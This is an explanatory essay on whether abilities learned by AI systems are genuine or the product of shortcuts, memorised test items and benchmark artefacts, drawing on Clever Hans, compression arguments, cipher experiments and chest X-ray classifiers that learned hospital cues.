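# Are the General Abilities That AI Systems Learn Genuine, or Are They Shortcuts and Benchmark Artefacts?

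## What makes a learned ability genuine

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a general method, such as predicting text, and afterwards find that it can translate, write software or solve mathematics problems, although nobody programmed these abilities into it. They measure the abilities with benchmarks, which are standardised tests with fixed questions and scoring rules. A high score can reflect an ability that carries over to new problems, but it can also result from answers that appeared in the training data, a misleading cue in the questions, or a fault in the test. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured progress each of these explains.

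In the early 1900s, psychologists faced much the same question about Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, agreed to an investigation. In 1904, a commission that included two zoologists, a psychologist, a horse trainer and a circus manager tested Hans at length and found no trickery, according to the course provider FutureLearn. The commission was right about that, and it passed the case on to a young psychologist, Oskar Pfungst, who changed the conditions under which Hans answered.

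In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes varying what the questioner knew. He showed the horse cards with numerals on them, sometimes so that nobody present could see the number. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each test knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31. The answers evidently came from the people, though this control did not show how they reached the horse.

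Pfungst put large blinders on Hans and tested him both with and without the questioner in view. Hans was right 89% of the time in the 56 tests where he saw the questioner, and 6% of the time in the 35 where he certainly did not. He wore the blinders in both groups, so discomfort cannot explain the failures. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans kept straining to peer over the edge, and in 39 of 108 tests the observers could not tell whether he had seen the questioner. He answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten had counted such doubtful cases as tests without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual signal.

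The signal was a movement of the head. Questioners leaned forward slightly after posing a problem, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and he stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and got 20 taps. In the same way, he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and got 14.

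### Training and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

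After pre-training, developers train the model further, using reinforcement learning among other methods. The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check of whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program runs as it should.

Both stages reward the model's output, however the model produced it. Suppose the training text contains the line "17 + 25 = 42". Training can make "42" more probable by changing the weights so that they store that line or so that they implement some procedure for addition, and the improvement on that line can be the same either way. Because nobody writes down the rule the model learns, nobody can look up afterwards which of the two it acquired.

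A benchmark score also doesn't reflect how the model arrived at its answers. GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems, works like most benchmarks. Software called a harness sends the model each question and compares its final answer with a stored key, and the score is the share that match. The harness also determines what information the model receives, what it retains and what it can use during the test, which can affect the score considerably.

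A further difficulty is that language models can train on the questions used to test them. Statistics textbooks advise keeping test questions from whoever builds the system, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for anyone to download, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they drove progress anyway. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), dates the deep learning boom to a single 2012 result on one benchmark, the ImageNet test of image recognition. But language models learn from text collected across the internet, including benchmark questions, and most developers neither track nor disclose the overlap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

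### Four explanations of a high score

A model that gets 90% on a mathematics benchmark may have memorised the items. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains test questions, their answers or close equivalents.

A model may instead have practised on near-copies of test items, which are the same problems in different words or with other names and numbers. This is called soft contamination when the wording differs enough that text-matching filters miss the overlap. Such a model can do more than recite answers, but perhaps not much more.

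A system may instead use a cue that happens to go with the right answer, as the horse Hans did. This kind of decision rule is a shortcut if it scores well on the usual test but fails once someone removes or reverses the cue. Robert Geirhos and colleagues have classified the varieties. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts a 2019 example, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly relied on a copyright tag present in many of the horse pictures.

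The remaining possibility is that the model applies a procedure that works on new problems, which is what most people take the score to mean.

All four produce the same 90%, so telling them apart takes a second observation, and a different one for each pair.

| Explanations to separate | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory or near-copies | Reword the question and change its numbers | Memory fails, practice on near-copies succeeds |
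| Memory or cue | Write new questions that keep the cue | Memory fails, the cue succeeds |
| Memory or working procedure | Write new questions after training has ended | Memory fails, the procedure succeeds |
| Near-copies or cue | Keep the familiar type of question, remove the cue | Practice succeeds, the cue fails |
| Near-copies or working procedure | Use a type of problem absent from the training data | Practice fails, the procedure succeeds |
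| Cue or working procedure | Remove or reverse the cue and change nothing else | The cue fails, the procedure succeeds |

Real models have memorised some test items and work out others, so researchers look for a drop in the score and rarely see it fall to zero.

Memorization can also be detected more directly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models of the Qwen2.5 family only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of questions from well-known mathematics benchmarks and measured how closely their continuations matched the missing text. It found strong signs of contamination, but it also reports that the models did well on more recently released problem sets. So completing a question word for word shows that a model saw it in training, but not that the model would otherwise have failed to solve it.

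Cues call for something like Pfungst's blinders. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*: an AI system seemed to reason well about diagrams in scientific papers, until someone posed the questions without the diagrams and the system could still answer them. Something in the wording went with the right answer. (In principle memory of the items could produce the same result, which is why the table asks for new questions that keep the cue.)

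It is hardest to tell whether a model has learned a working procedure or is relying on near-copies of the problem in its training data. A perturbation test changes details that should not matter, or alters the rule itself, to see whether the answers follow. It catches memorisation and the use of many superficial cues, but a model that has seen ten thousand variations on one type of problem may still pass. Held-out items, which developers kept out of training, often come from the same source as the training items and so have the same weakness. An out-of-distribution test, whose items differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish the two, but building one with confidence requires knowing what the training data were, and outsiders do not know this for most leading models. There is also no sharp line at which a near-copy becomes a new problem, so the result tends to be an estimate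 of how far the ability extends.

### When the test hides the ability

Low scores can also mislead. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone manages on a given occasion. For example, a student who knows the material may freeze in the exam. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that the distinction also applies to language models, and they call the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing "auxiliary oversight".

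Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. One is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical, and the other is to compare the probabilities it assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They found that the two methods give different results and that comparing probabilities often gives better ones. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from keeping track of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model that has only been pre-trained may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format, even though its probabilities favour the correct completion.

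A benchmark artefact is a score, high or low, that results from the design of the test. To check whether a low score is an artefact or reflects a missing ability, researchers can keep the problem the same and change the suspected obstacle, for example by using another answer format, giving more room to write, or providing a calculator if the test is not about arithmetic. If the score jumps, the obstacle was at least part of the cause of the low score.

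Anyone can blame any failure on the test after the fact, so a person who uses this defence should name the obstacle and show that removing it helps. The help must not give away the answer. A hint that narrows the options, or a worked example too close to the question, cues the system much as Clever Hans's questioners cued the horse.

### Three standards of genuineness

People who agree on all the observations can still disagree about whether an ability is genuine, because they may apply different standards. Many researchers require reliable transfer, meaning that the system solves new problems across the ability's range most of the time. Others require the right internal procedure, and want to look inside the network before they call the ability genuine. Some care mainly about how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is how the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence.

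An ability can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A pocket calculator adds any two numbers that fit on its display, and does so by a correct procedure, but it will never learn to do anything else. A chess program might win from almost any position by using thousands of special-purpose rules, without anything a player would recognise as a plan. A network could carry digits exactly as a schoolchild does and still lose track of its position in a very long sum. Someone who understands a card game after two hands has learned efficiently, but may still lose the next ten.

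Checking whether a system uses the right procedure is useful because no finite test covers every problem, and someone who knows the mechanism can predict failures that nobody has tried yet. A horse that reads small head movements should do badly when the questioner stands far away, and Pfungst found that Hans answered accurately at up to three and a half metres and never beyond four and a half. But "right" easily comes to mean "the way a person does it". The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for a mistake of this kind, which *Agentic Large Language Models* describes as dismissing a capacity because it does not look recognisably human. Researchers can test transfer without first deciding which procedures are right.

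By that standard, a genuine ability is one that holds across the whole range of problems its name implies, including problems unlike those in training. Genuineness comes in degrees, and it depends heavily on how the ability is named. Hans could not do arithmetic, but he was very good at reading people's movements, including those of several questioners besides his owner, and that ability was genuine. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that he was a genius horse, but at something other than what people had supposed.

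### Construct validity

Nobody can observe something like personality directly, so psychologists have long had to worry about whether their tests measure what they are said to measure. They call the degree to which a test does this its construct validity. A test can fall short by leaving out important parts of the ability or trait, or by also requiring an unrelated skill.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how the makers of language model benchmarks deal with this. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a small language model reduced them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark.

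Of these 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many (42.6%) drew at least partly on existing benchmarks, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Most (81.3%) scored answers at least partly by exact matching against a key.

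The way a test's questions are chosen affects what a good score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is weak evidence of ability to do the same mathematics with awkward numbers. The researchers consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, though they think its scores have probably risen partly through contamination. They are more wary when readers treat those scores as evidence of "logical reasoning" rather than of the ability to solve math problems.

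The review has limitations. Where two reviewers read the same article, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. More importantly, the review counts what authors reported, so a benchmark may be good even if its makers offered no evidence of validity. The percentages also do not measure how far off any particular score is.

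*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Seventeen of the benchmarks were for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and the rest were for safety. If benchmarks measure what their labels say, the rankings from two reasoning tests should agree more closely than those from a reasoning test and a knowledge test. Among the capability benchmarks, however, rankings often agreed about as well across labels as within them. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to test the same subject. The rankings from one measure in BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

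The correlations in the result on capabilities fit two explanations. The tests may measure much the same thing under different names. Or the tests may all be sound, and training may have made some models better at nearly everything, so reasoning and knowledge rise together and the rankings look alike.

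## The argument from general learning methods

If training does make some models better at nearly everything at once, a natural explanation is that the training method is itself general. Many people go a step further and treat the generality of the method as a reason to think that the resulting abilities are genuine. Laid out in steps, their argument goes like this:

1. Nobody wrote the ability into the system.
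2. The method that produced it is general, and nobody tuned it to the test.
3. Predicting varied data well requires capturing whatever produced the data.
4. So an ability that arises in this way and scores well is probably genuine.

The first premise is true of nearly everything a modern model does, but it was also true of Clever Hans, a horse that nobody had taught to watch people's heads. The absence of a programmer rules out a trick that somebody wrote by hand, but not one that the system picked up by itself. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premises about the method and about prediction.

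### Sutton's essay and Sutskever's detective novel

The case for general methods draws heavily on Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search, combined with learning from self-play, also prevailed in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. According to Sutton, building in human knowledge helped at first in each case but later held back progress.

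This claim is about which methods win, not what the winning systems have learned. The chess example shows why that difference matters. The defeated researchers complained that brute-force search was not a general strategy and not how people play. They had a point about the strategy, but the program really could play chess, including from positions nobody had prepared it for.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) describes the general method more specifically in *The New Associationism*. He traces language models, image generators and game-playing programs to one mechanism, the gradual correction of errors, which pre-training applies to text. In text, the next word supplies the right answer. In other fields, researchers had to work out how to construct a target for the system, and Rothschild considers this work underrated. It also weakens the premise that nobody tuned the method to the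 test, because people decide what the system will practise on and can choose data that closely resemble a benchmark without changing the method.

The best-known defence of the premise about prediction comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. He gave it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In Alan Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever uses the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the culprit's name, and the model has to predict it. Sutskever argues that the better a system predicts such words, the more of the story it must have understood. He calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network that learns the statistics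 of text well enough ends up with a representation of the process that produced it.

He had some evidence for this. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. It found that one unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network had not been trained to do this. Sutskever also mentions that models which have never processed an image still treat red as closer to orange than to blue.

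The detective novel is a less convincing example than it first appears, because a reader can often name the culprit without following the clues, by picking the least likely suspect or the helpful character whom the author introduced early and then neglected. If the novel is famous, the model's training data may also include a plot summary. Predicting the name correctly would show understanding only if the model could not have used these other methods. Sutskever himself was cautious about the networks' abilities in 2023. He told Huang that they had many of them but not very reliably, and he called reliability the biggest obstacle to the networks being useful.

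In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever also rejects the view that a system that predicts people can only copy them. He says one can ask a good enough network what a person with great insight would do. But if few such people contributed to the training text, the answer depends on how well the network's representation works beyond that text, which is the point in dispute.

### Prediction as compression

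Sutskever describes training as compression, and this part of his argument has an exact mathematical basis. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. A symbol to which the model assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 therefore takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10.

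Arithmetic coding comes very close to this code length. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first symbol, each as wide as its symbol's probability. The sender keeps the slice for the actual symbol, divides it in the same way for the next symbol, and continues to the end of the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) uses the text "AIXI" as an example. The letter A leaves the slice from 0 to 0.45, and the I after it leaves 0.09 to 0.36. The message is a binary fraction that identifies the final slice. Good predictions leave a wide slice, which takes few digits to identify, and the receiver can recover the text by running the same model.

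The number of bits needed to encode the text is the sum of −log₂ *p* over all its symbols, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each symbol. Developers minimise this quantity in pre-training, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained on text from websites, books and software. They gave it patches of photographs and recordings of speech, converted into characters. It compressed the images to 48.0% of their size and the speech to 21.0% according to the paper's results table, or 43.4% and 16.4% according to the abstract. Either way, it beat PNG, a format designed for images, which reached 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, which reached 30.3%. This is good evidence for the premise about prediction, since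 Chinchilla could hardly have relied on memory of similar files.

The same experiment includes a warning. The researchers also trained small networks on nothing but Wikipedia text. The largest of these compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its size, about twice as well as the common compression program gzip. But it expanded the images to 215.8% and the speech to 228.2%, so that sending the raw files would have been cheaper. The objective was the same as Chinchilla's and the data were much narrower. (Chinchilla is also about 20,000 times as large, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of size.)

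The benefit of solving the murder in Sutskever's detective novel can also be measured in bits. Suppose the novel has 100,000 words and eight equally plausible suspects. A model that has not followed the plot needs 3 bits to encode the culprit's name, and a model that has solved the case needs almost none. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its size, and at that rate the whole novel takes about 400,000 bits. Solving the murder therefore reduces the total by less than one part in 100,000. Spelling, grammar and stock phrases offer far larger savings, so a model can predict text very well on average while remaining poor at deduction. Sutskever's argument does become stronger as models improve, because once a model has mastered the easy regularities, the only savings left are in the hard ones.

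### The cost of a multiplication table

A network trained to reduce its prediction error could store the answers or learn a procedure for producing them. The usual argument for why it would learn the procedure is that procedures are shorter. For example, a
table of the products of every two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. The largest, 998,001, just fits into 20 bits, so the table takes 20 million bits. A network that learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so that 12 × 34 equals 34 × 12, could save almost half of this. A program for long multiplication is far shorter. If it took 4,000 bits, it would use the same space as 200 entries in the table.

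With 100 training problems, storing the answers takes 2,000 bits, which is less than the procedure takes. With 10,000 problems from all over the table, storage takes 200,000 bits and the procedure is much shorter. Compression theory makes this precise for an ideal predictor named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The predictor combines the predictions of every possible program, giving a program of *L* bits the weight 2 to the power −*L*. To encode any data, it needs at most *L* more bits than the best program, where *L* is that program's length. So if a short procedure produced the data, the ideal predictor soon does about as well as someone who knows the procedure.

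Skewed data change the result. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 training problems multiply some number by 10, and only ten are anything else. The rule "write a zero after the first number" might take 100 bits, and storing the ten exceptions another 200. This solution fits the training data perfectly in 300 bits, while real multiplication takes 4,000. It will also get about 99.9% on held-out problems from the same source, but only about 0.2% on problems drawn evenly from the whole table. With these numbers, multiplication becomes the shorter solution only when there are more than 195 exceptions, or roughly 2% of the problems.

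The argument has a gap, though, because real training does not count the length of the solution. Delétang and colleagues point out that Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes. If the model counts as part of the message, a one-gigabyte file "compresses" to about 140 times its original size. The ordinary training error leaves out the weights, which could hold 56,000 copies of the multiplication table, so minimizing that error does not force a network to learn the short program.

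Fresh data can close much of the gap. If the model meets each problem only once, and we record its error before it trains on that problem, stored answers are useless because the next problem is always new. A model that stores answers still needs 20 bits for each new answer, while one that has found the procedure needs almost none. Information theorists call this method prequential coding. It adds the errors made during training to the size of the training program, and leaves out the weights. Delétang and colleagues note that very large networks can compress well by this measure. I think this is the most defensible version of the claim that prediction requires capturing the source, but it still depends on varied data, because a model can keep succeeding by writing a zero if the new problems all come from the times-10 source.

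### Underspecification and simple features

Even with plentiful data, several solutions usually score equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. They trained an image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and other chance details. The 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the altered pictures.

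The differences between seeds are small compared with the 56-point drop that all the models shared. Chance explains which model coped slightly better, but the shared drop must have a common cause, perhaps that training on ordinary photographs did not require the networks to handle pixelation. Another experiment shows the role of chance more clearly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between this gender bias and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Some versions relied on gender stereotypes far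 more than others, but their scores on the usual test did not reveal the difference.

Training also favours some of the available solutions over others. The algorithm changes the weights most where a small change reduces the error most, so a network tends to learn easily detected features first. Once such a feature accounts for most of the answers, little error remains to drive the learning of anything harder. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. The argument from general methods depends on a bias towards simple solutions, because without one a network could just store the table. But a cue is often simpler than the procedure, as writing a zero is simpler than multiplying, so the same bias can lead a network to learn the cue instead.

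Sometimes relying on the cue is the best available solution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots, and chest X-ray classifiers have gone wrong in similar ways. The ink marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on held-out pictures, and more data of the same kind would only have reinforced the reliance on them.

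### Common and rare ciphers

These examples come from systems trained for one narrow task. Language models learn from far more varied data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text than on equally hard tasks that are rare. They also expected it to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer and probability ought not to matter.

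Shift ciphers are a good test of whether a model has learned a general method. A shift cipher moves every letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so anyone who can undo a shift of 13 should be able to undo a shift of 2. Internet forums use the shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and explanations of ciphers tend to use shifts of 1 or 3 (Julius Caesar's choice). McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 100 sentences in all 25 shifts and told it the shift each time. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about half with a shift of 13. For every other shift it decoded less than 3%, including 2% for a shift of 2.

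That is roughly what a partial table would produce. The letter pairs for one shift take only about 130 bits to store, so the popular shifts need little space, and there is little benefit in storing the rest. Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 converted Celsius to Fahrenheit correctly 33% of the time, but never succeeded when the researchers changed the formula from 9/5 and 32 to 7/5 and 31. It sorted words with 80% accuracy in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. With numbers, it scored 82% and 80% in the two directions, which are about equally common in web text. The similar scores on numbers make it hard to attribute the drop on words to a general difficulty with sorting in reverse.

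Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With the shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for scrambled ones. When it failed, it often produced fluent English that had little to do with the message. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which scores each possible answer by multiplying how well it fits the coded message by how probable it was to begin with. If the decoding is certain, only one answer fits, so its initial probability makes no difference. The initial probability largely determines the answer when the decoding is uncertain.

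In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) isolated such preferences in small models from Google and Meta. They asked the models which shift had produced strings of random letters, which contain no evidence for any shift. Each model still favoured some shifts over others.

McCoy and colleagues say that rare tasks are harder for the models, not impossible. They asked for answers without letting the models work step by step. Later work supports their caution. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that generates instructions for a task, and suggests that for ciphers the instructions help by explaining how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. The gains were larger on the less common shifts, although one model, GPT-4o, got worse. Such instructions supply part of the procedure, so a gain shows that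 a model can follow the rule but is little evidence of whether it had already learned it.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems made a larger difference. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. GPT-4 had correctly made an acronym from the second letters of a list of words 3% of the time, while o1 did so 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. It is hard to see how o1 could have done this without something close to a general procedure.

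The old pattern had not gone away completely. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It wrote more hidden reasoning for rare acronyms than for common ones, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", accuracy was again lower for reverse order than for alphabetical order. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, and these percentages can't be assumed to apply to them. But it is still useful to test harder items and measure the length of the reasoning, because either can reveal a difference that a near-perfect score on an easy test hides.

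### Artificial grammars in people

Psychologists had a very similar argument about human learners. In 1967 Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters that followed the rules of an artificial grammar, without telling them this. In a grammar that later experiments used, for example, MTTV and VXVRXVT are legal and MXVT is not. Reber then told his subjects that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings into legal and illegal ones. They did better than chance but could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had absorbed the grammar unconsciously, through mere exposure.

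In *Implicit Learning* (2008), Pierre Perruchet, one of Reber's critics, reviews the dispute that followed. Lee Brooks proposed that people remember particular strings and accept new ones that look similar. He and John Vokey later built test strings that varied similarity and legality separately, and found that both affected people's judgements. Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau suspected that people had learned which pairs of letters occur together. They trained one group on whole strings and another only on the pairs, which contain no higher-level rules, and the two groups did about equally well.

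Another experiment in the review closely resembles shortcut learning. People did arithmetic on four-digit numbers that all contained a 3. When they later chose between new numbers, they preferred those with a 3 but could not explain why. Other researchers showed that people succeeded at least partly by rejecting numbers with repeated digits, which are less likely when one digit is guaranteed to be a 3. The preference was therefore not clear evidence that people had learned the rule unconsciously.

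To test whether people had learned a grammar's rules or only fragments of its strings, researchers changed the letters. Replacing every M with C and every X with P, for example, removes the familiar letter pairs but keeps the grammar intact. Reber and others found that people still beat chance on the new strings, and Reber took this as decisive evidence that they had learned the rules. Perruchet gives two reasons for doubt. People usually do worse with the new letters than with the old ones, but someone who had learned the rules should do equally well with both. Changing the letters also preserves the pattern of repetitions, so the new version of MTTV still has a double letter in the middle. Someone who has noticed where repeats tend to occur can therefore beat chance without knowing the grammar.

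What people carry over also depends on what they were doing while they learned. Whittlesea and Dorken (1997), in *Implicit learning*, describe one of their experiments, in which one group memorised legal strings and another had to say whether a marked letter appeared elsewhere in the same string. The group that memorised did worse when the letters changed, while the group that looked for repeats did equally well with old and new letters. Both groups had studied the same strings, so the difference came from the task.

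The dispute was never fully settled. Some psychologists hold that people learn both rules and statistics, because people still learn something when experimenters remove the simplest regularities. Perruchet answers that experimenters can never be sure they have removed every useful regularity.

### The premise that fails

The premise about prediction is not true in general. To predict data well, a system has to learn only those things about their source that noticeably improve its predictions, and with skewed data that can be very little. The network that learned to write a zero meets the argument's other premises. Nobody programmed its rule, its training method could be perfectly general, and it scores 99.9% on held-out problems.

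The argument does support a starting estimate of how likely an ability is to be genuine, and that estimate should be higher for some abilities than for others. Most long sentences in a new text have never occurred before, so a store of sentences could not account for a model's fluent English, and no single cue would keep working across so many subjects and styles. It is therefore reasonable to expect, even before testing, that the model has learned a working procedure for producing English. If a task is rare in the training data, or appears there in only a few standard forms, the model could plausibly be relying on a partial table of answers or a cue, and a high score alone does not show otherwise.

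An older objection comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks, because they learn from frequencies, would fail to acquire the systematic rules that much of human thought needs. Rothschild replies that the record of language models is evidence against this, though he grants that people can still debate how systematic the models are. Researchers have since found small networks that first memorised arithmetic problems and then learned a rule for them. So learning from statistics can lead to a rule, but whether it did so in a particular case depends on evidence from the data, the training and the model's behaviour on problems that shortcuts can't solve.

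## Chest X-ray and sentence models that learned the wrong cue

Ordinary tests rarely include problems that shortcuts can't solve, because developers usually take the test and training data from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

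The paper sorts the rules a network might learn into four nested groups. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel" (both shapes contain white pixels). The second contains the rules that fit the training pictures, though some of these rules fail on any other picture, which is called overfitting. The third contains the rules that also work on new pictures from the same source, including shortcuts. The smallest contains the intended rules, which keep working when the source changes.

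Testing on held-out pictures from the same source can reveal overfitting but not a shortcut. A network could sort the stars and moons by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller, and all three rules give the right answer on every held-out picture. Varying the size of the shapes would rule out pixel counting, and moving them would rule out position, but somebody has to suspect the cue before designing the test. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that people care about shape.

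Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its behaviour. This is a sensible default, but a shortcut adequately explains a score only if it accounts for the successes as well as the failures. Two sets of experiments on chest X-rays show how much work it takes to test whether it does.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital to train and test networks. They kept another 3,807 images from Indiana for testing only. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives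 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, achieves an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. If we randomly pair a pneumonia image with one of the others, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH roughly 73% of the time, and the rule ranks these pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of those right by chance.

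The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But the network could identify the source without the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in each NIH image were each enough on their own.

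This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To find out, Zech and colleagues varied the cue, much as Pfungst had done with the horse. Each of their training sets had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of the patients had pneumonia. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the cases were divided equally, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The networks evidently used the cue more when it was more informative, and they got worse at recognising pneumonia elsewhere.

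The network trained on images from both hospitals had probably learned something about pneumonia, and the hospital cue then inflated its score on the pooled images. On images from a single hospital, where recognising the hospital is no help, it still reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana is no worse. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the researchers behind the stars and moons example, is therefore wrong to claim that the classifier looked only at the tokens.

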